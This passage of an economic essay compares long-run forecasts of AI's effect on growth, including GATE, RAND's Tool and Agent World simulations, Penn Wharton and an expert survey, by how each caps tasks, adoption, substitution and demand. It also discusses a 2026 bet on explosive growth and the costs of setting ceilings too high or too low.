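
The most likely ceiling gives a gain of 59 percent, which is also the median. The average is 72 percent, because the higher ceilings raise the gain more than the lowest one reduces it. A forecaster who reported only the result for 62.4 percent would leave out a 40 percent chance that the gain is at least 85 percent. Publishing all four rows also lets readers substitute their own probabilities.

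Other uncertain inputs should be varied too. With the ceiling at 62.4 percent, changing σ to 0.3 gives a gain of 51 percent and changing it to 0.7 gives 67 percent, so the ceiling on the affected share matters more than σ in this example. If the log gain keeps rising, σ becomes more important.

New evidence should change the probabilities in proportion to how well it distinguishes between the ceilings. Another year of rapid growth in office use of AI would hardly change the probabilities, because it is consistent with all four ceilings. Robots that could care for patients or wire buildings at a competitive cost would make the two lowest ceilings much less plausible, even if very few were in use.

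## What ceilings change in published long-run forecasts

Published estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth differ more than a hundredfold. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, contrasts Acemoglu's figure of about 0.1 percentage points a year with ARK Invest's view that 7 percent growth is plausible and Epoch AI's view that growth could exceed 20 percent under certain conditions. The estimates differ partly because forecasters let different quantities level off.

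The table below compares forecasts on this basis, including several from earlier sections. Epoch AI describes its GATE simulation model in the technical paper *GATE* (2025). The RAND simulation comes from Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. It also cites the projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

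"Yes" means the forecaster sets a limit, and a dash means the forecast has no separate setting for it. Under substitution, "yes" means σ is below one, so slow tasks hold back output.

| Forecast | Horizon | Result | Tasks | Adoption | Gain per task | Substitution | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | TFP 0.66% higher | yes, 20% | yes, 23% | yes | no, shares fixed | no |
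| Penn Wharton | 2075 | GDP 3.7% higher | implied | implied | implied | – | – |
| Aghion and Bunel | 10 years | TFP 6.8% higher | yes, 60% | yes, 50% | yes | no, shares fixed | no |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | 2060 | income 15% higher | limit rises | – | no | yes | no |
| BIS model, demand bottleneck | no date | growth rises, then falls below 2% | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Expert survey, all scenarios | 2050 | 2.5% growth | judgment | judgment | judgment | judgment | judgment |
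| Expert survey, rapid AI progress | 2050 | about 4% growth | almost none | judgment | judgment | judgment | judgment |
| RAND, AI as a tool | 2045 | 0.2 points of extra growth | yes, AI only assists | – | – | – | – |
| RAND, AI as an agent | 2045 | 3.8 points more than as a tool | no | no | – | – | – |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2030 | 15.4% growth | yes, 62% | yes, 100% | no | yes | no |
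| Jones and Tonetti, computer speed | 2040 | 13% growth | limit rises | – | no | yes | no |
| GATE, default settings | about 10 years | 6% to 60% growth | yes, 100% | no | yes, but remote | yes | no |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2100 | even odds of about 30% growth, if AI can broadly replace labour | no | – | – | – | – |
| Davidson and colleagues | 6 years | infinite output | yes, 5% outside software research | – | no | – | – |

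Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation and GATE differ mainly in how fast machines take over further tasks. Both set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below one, but the first adds 15 percent to income by 2060 and the second can add more than that in a single year. Weak links alone therefore don't explain why some forecasts are cautious and others dramatic. Few forecasters limit demand at all.

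### Tightening the limits in GATE

GATE simulates a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. For each task AI can do, computing power supplies "digital workers" that can do the job of a person.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.61. (The paper gives ρ = −0.65, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).) AI can eventually do every task. Epoch AI includes physical limits on computing, but these still allow chips to become 100,000 times as efficient per dollar and total computing to grow about 20-billion-fold.

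Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* model (2025) reports growth of 2 to 20 times the historical 3 percent a year while automation spreads, and advises against treating such results as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent a year at 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The model's default settings also gave 23 percent growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely.

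Potlogea and Ho made three changes at once to slow growth in the model. They cut the return on research spending, made investors unsure how much AI could automate, and stopped workers from changing tasks. World output then grew by 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, and growth still passed 30 percent a year around full automation.

None of these changes puts a ceiling on what AI can do. The investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, but in the simulation it does automate more. GATE also allows a cap on automation itself, for example at 80 percent of tasks. The model's settings and the ceiling formulas from earlier sections are enough to calculate how far output could then rise. The table compares output with that of an economy without AI, once buildings and ordinary machines have grown in proportion. The lower σ, 0.17,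 is the lowest value GATE allows.

| Most that AI can ever do | σ = 0.61, workers move | σ = 0.61, workers stay | σ = 0.17, workers move | σ = 0.17, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of tasks | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.07 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 80% | 59 times | 12 times | 6.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 95% | 2,000 times | 100 times | 36 times | 1.8 times |

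If automation stopped at 30 percent of tasks, the default economy could grow by 20 percent a year for at most five years. With a cap of 80 percent, it could grow at that rate for about 22 years, so the cap would hardly affect a forecast for the 2030s. But if σ were 0.17 and workers could not move, growth at that rate would end in under two years with the same cap. The effect of an 80 percent cap therefore depends heavily on σ and on whether workers can move, both of which forecasters know only roughly.

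Scarce land and natural resources have no effect in the default settings because their exponent in the production function is zero. Raising it to 0.3, the highest value allowed, lowers the 59-fold ceiling to about 9-fold.

GATE leaves out some forces that would speed up growth and others that would slow it down. It holds productivity outside AI constant, and it treats software as a full substitute for people in physical work, although many physical tasks need robots. In the table's terms, it also has no adoption ceiling, because it omits regulatory, legal and social obstacles. *On Not Feeling the AGI* criticises this omission, which matters most for forecasts of the next few years.

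### Removing the human limit on research

Sytsma's RAND study compares two extreme scenarios. In Tool World, AI assists people but never replaces them, so the human population limits how many researchers there can be. In Agent World, AI systems can do the research themselves, so the number of researchers grows with computing power. Sytsma simulates the period from 2025 to 2045 many times with different inputs.

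Agent World grows faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median simulation. In different places, the study gives Agent World's economy in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times or nearly four times the size of Tool World's. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only about 2.1 times as large, and a gap of 2.6 points about 1.7 times. The average ratio is higher because output in a few simulations is larger by several orders of magnitude, so the median describes a typical result better.

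In about 2 percent of simulations, Tool World grows faster than Agent World despite the limit, because Agent World's AI agents are inefficient and short of computing power. But Agent World's advantage reaches 25 points or more when AI makes up at least 90 percent of the research workforce. Even a small remaining human share can therefore matter a great deal, as it does in the models with weak links.

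### Forecasts that stay close to past growth

The Penn Wharton projection is that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. This adds about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth in the first decade and 0.05 over the next four decades, and the long-run boost is below 0.04. The extra growth fades when tasks, adoption and savings all level off. These limits are defensible for 2035, but extending them to 2075 leaves almost no room for AI to take over new kinds of work in half a century, so the ceiling is probably too low.

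The expert survey also produced modest numbers, but in a different way. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public about three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. This scenario assumes that most of the ceiling on tasks is gone.

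Economists nevertheless expect GDP growth of only 3.5 percent a year in that scenario, compared with a median of 2.5 percent across all scenarios. If the difference lasted from 2026 to 2050, output would be about 26 percent higher. Respondents attributed their caution to slow adoption, ageing populations, policy responses and shortages of infrastructure. In effect, they expect the binding limits to be on turning AI's capabilities into economic output.

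Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mostly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less about how soon it will arrive. The survey is therefore more useful today than its date suggests. Progress since March 2026 should make the rapid scenario more likely, but it provides little direct evidence of how fast the economy would grow in that scenario. The 3.5 percent is still a judgment by respondents who have never seen such an economy.

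### Converting growth rates into levels

Moll and Imas, who doubt that double-digit growth will arrive in the next 10 to 15 years, accept that AI's capabilities are exploding. They suggest that forecasters first ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate:

annual growth rate = (later level / present level)^(1/15) − 1

For a doubling this gives 4.7 percent a year, and for a tenfold rise 16.6 percent. The table extends the calculation to other rates.

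| Annual growth | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |
| 100% | 33,000 times | 1.1 billion times |

Moll and Imas quote forecasts near the bottom of this table. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay "Situational Awareness", said the coming decade could bring growth of 30 percent a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

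A slow start raises the required growth rates further. If growth stays at 2 percent a year for the first five years, a tenfold rise within 15 years requires growth of almost 25 percent a year for the last ten.

The exercise tests sustained growth well but is less useful for a short burst. If an economy grows 15 percent in one year and 2 percent in each of the other 14, people end up 1.5 times as rich, compared with 1.35 times if it grows 2 percent every year. That level of income is plausible, so an objection to the burst has to rest on how fast an economy can change.

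### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas say that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10 percent. A textbook model produces explosive growth once machines can replace labour. They argue that such models depend on five assumptions all holding.

The first is fast automation across the whole economy, which is their strongest point. By the earlier calculation with σ at 0.3, growth of 13 percent a year requires machines to take over human tasks almost five times as fast as in the past. Most evidence of a much faster rate comes from software.

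The second is that people keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. GATE gives a reason to doubt that double-digit growth needs such spending. With σ at 0.61, spending moves away from automated tasks as they get cheaper, yet growth still passes 20 percent while more tasks are being automated. However, GATE models demand very simply and leaves out any shift towards personal services as people grow richer, which is part of what Moll and Imas expect.

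Third, somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest in producing it. The evidence here is against GATE. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output, which Potlogea and Ho contrast with the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Adding investor uncertainty and weaker research incentives lowered the share of world output only from 24 to 15 percent. They read the gap between modeled and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may see something the model leaves out. For a forecast, the size of the gap matters more than its cause, because the model's growth depends on that investment.

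The fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value. To reduce growth from 15 to 10 percent in a given year, attacks would have to cut that year's output by more than 4 percent. That would be a very large loss, and growth would rebound as systems recovered, so cyberattacks alone are unlikely to prevent double-digit growth for a whole decade.

The last is explosive technological progress caused by AI automating research. Some models do not rely on this. GATE, for example, holds general productivity constant and assumes that AI does not automate research, although spending improves chips and algorithms. Its growth comes mainly from adding digital workers. This kind of boom may level off after full automation, but it could last through the 10 to 15 years that Moll and Imas discuss.

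Double-digit growth for a few years therefore seems to depend more on fast automation and enormous investment than on the full list. Potlogea and Ho published the closest counter-case in June 2025, before Moll and Imas wrote. They don't claim that such growth is certain. They think it would be badly calibrated to put the probability that growth above 30 percent a year is possible this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes an earlier report on the subject and the work by Erdil and Besiroglu as useful thought experiments with limited methods.

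### The bet on growth through 2033

In August 2026 Moll and four others staked money on the question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms:

- The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033.
- They have staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, with all amounts adjusted for inflation.
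- The comparison is with the highest level reached up to a year before, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count.
- Only human beings count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

At four-to-one odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if such a year has a 20 percent chance, so a bettor can take that side without thinking explosive growth is likely. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but treats the disagreement as genuine.

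The bet's growth threshold is higher than the essay's. If growth ran at 12 percent a year from 2029 to 2033, Moll would win the bet even though the essay's main claim had proved wrong. Even the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues would be a close call, because its 15.4 percent growth is for total GDP. If the population grew by half a percent a year, growth per person would be about 14.8 percent.

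Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a longer bet, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, on whether either world output or world energy use will grow by 30 percent in a single year before 2043. A boom in machines and data centres could show up in energy use even if slow-growing services held back measured GDP.

### The costs of a missing ceiling and a low one

A forecast that omits a real ceiling may encourage companies to overbuild. Bruegel (2024) described analysts' worries that AI spending would exceed returns. Revenue has since grown very fast, but the amounts at risk are now larger. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* explains that suppliers have issued bonds backed by computer hardware or data-centre leases, and warns that the investment boom could end abruptly if investors decide that AI companies are asking for too much money. Lenders as well as AI companies would then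 lose money.

Spare computing capacity also loses value quickly. GATE assumes that computing equipment depreciates by 30 percent a year, so it loses about half its value after two idle years. A company that builds two years before its customers arrive therefore wastes much of its money, even if its forecast of eventual demand was right.

Leaving out a ceiling can also distort decisions about safety. Sytsma calculates that giving up Agent World until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. The calculation assumes that developers solve the safety problems and deploy AI without major disruption. If output in Agent World meets a limit that the model leaves out, the calculation overstates how large those benefits would need to be.

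Forecasts that set ceilings too low leave governments and companies unprepared. Epoch AI cites evidence that a chip plant takes about two years to build, so a country that expects little growth can't quickly expand supply when demand rises. Retraining programmes also have limited places, which is why faster automation permanently drove more workers out of the labour force in Levy Yeyati's simulations.

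The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that policymakers who misread the effects of AI may tighten too much or ease too soon. If a central bank underestimates how much the economy can produce, it may raise interest rates to cool a boom that isn't causing inflation. If it expects a productivity surge that never comes, it may keep rates too low.

A government that dismisses explosive growth would still have reason to plan for job losses, because the need to plan depends less on the growth ceiling than on how much work machines take over. In the survey's rapid scenario, experts expect growth of only about 4 percent, but also a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

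The two costs may differ, so the best plan may not follow the most likely forecast. Preparation is worth the money on average if it costs less than the avoidable loss multiplied by the probability of that loss. A government could justify spending up to a fifth of the avoidable loss if it accepted the bet's 20 percent probability, but only up to a hundredth if it put the probability at 1 percent. Worker retraining, which 72 percent of the economists in the survey support, is useful under a wide range of ceilings, while a power station built only for AI data centres pays off under far fewer.
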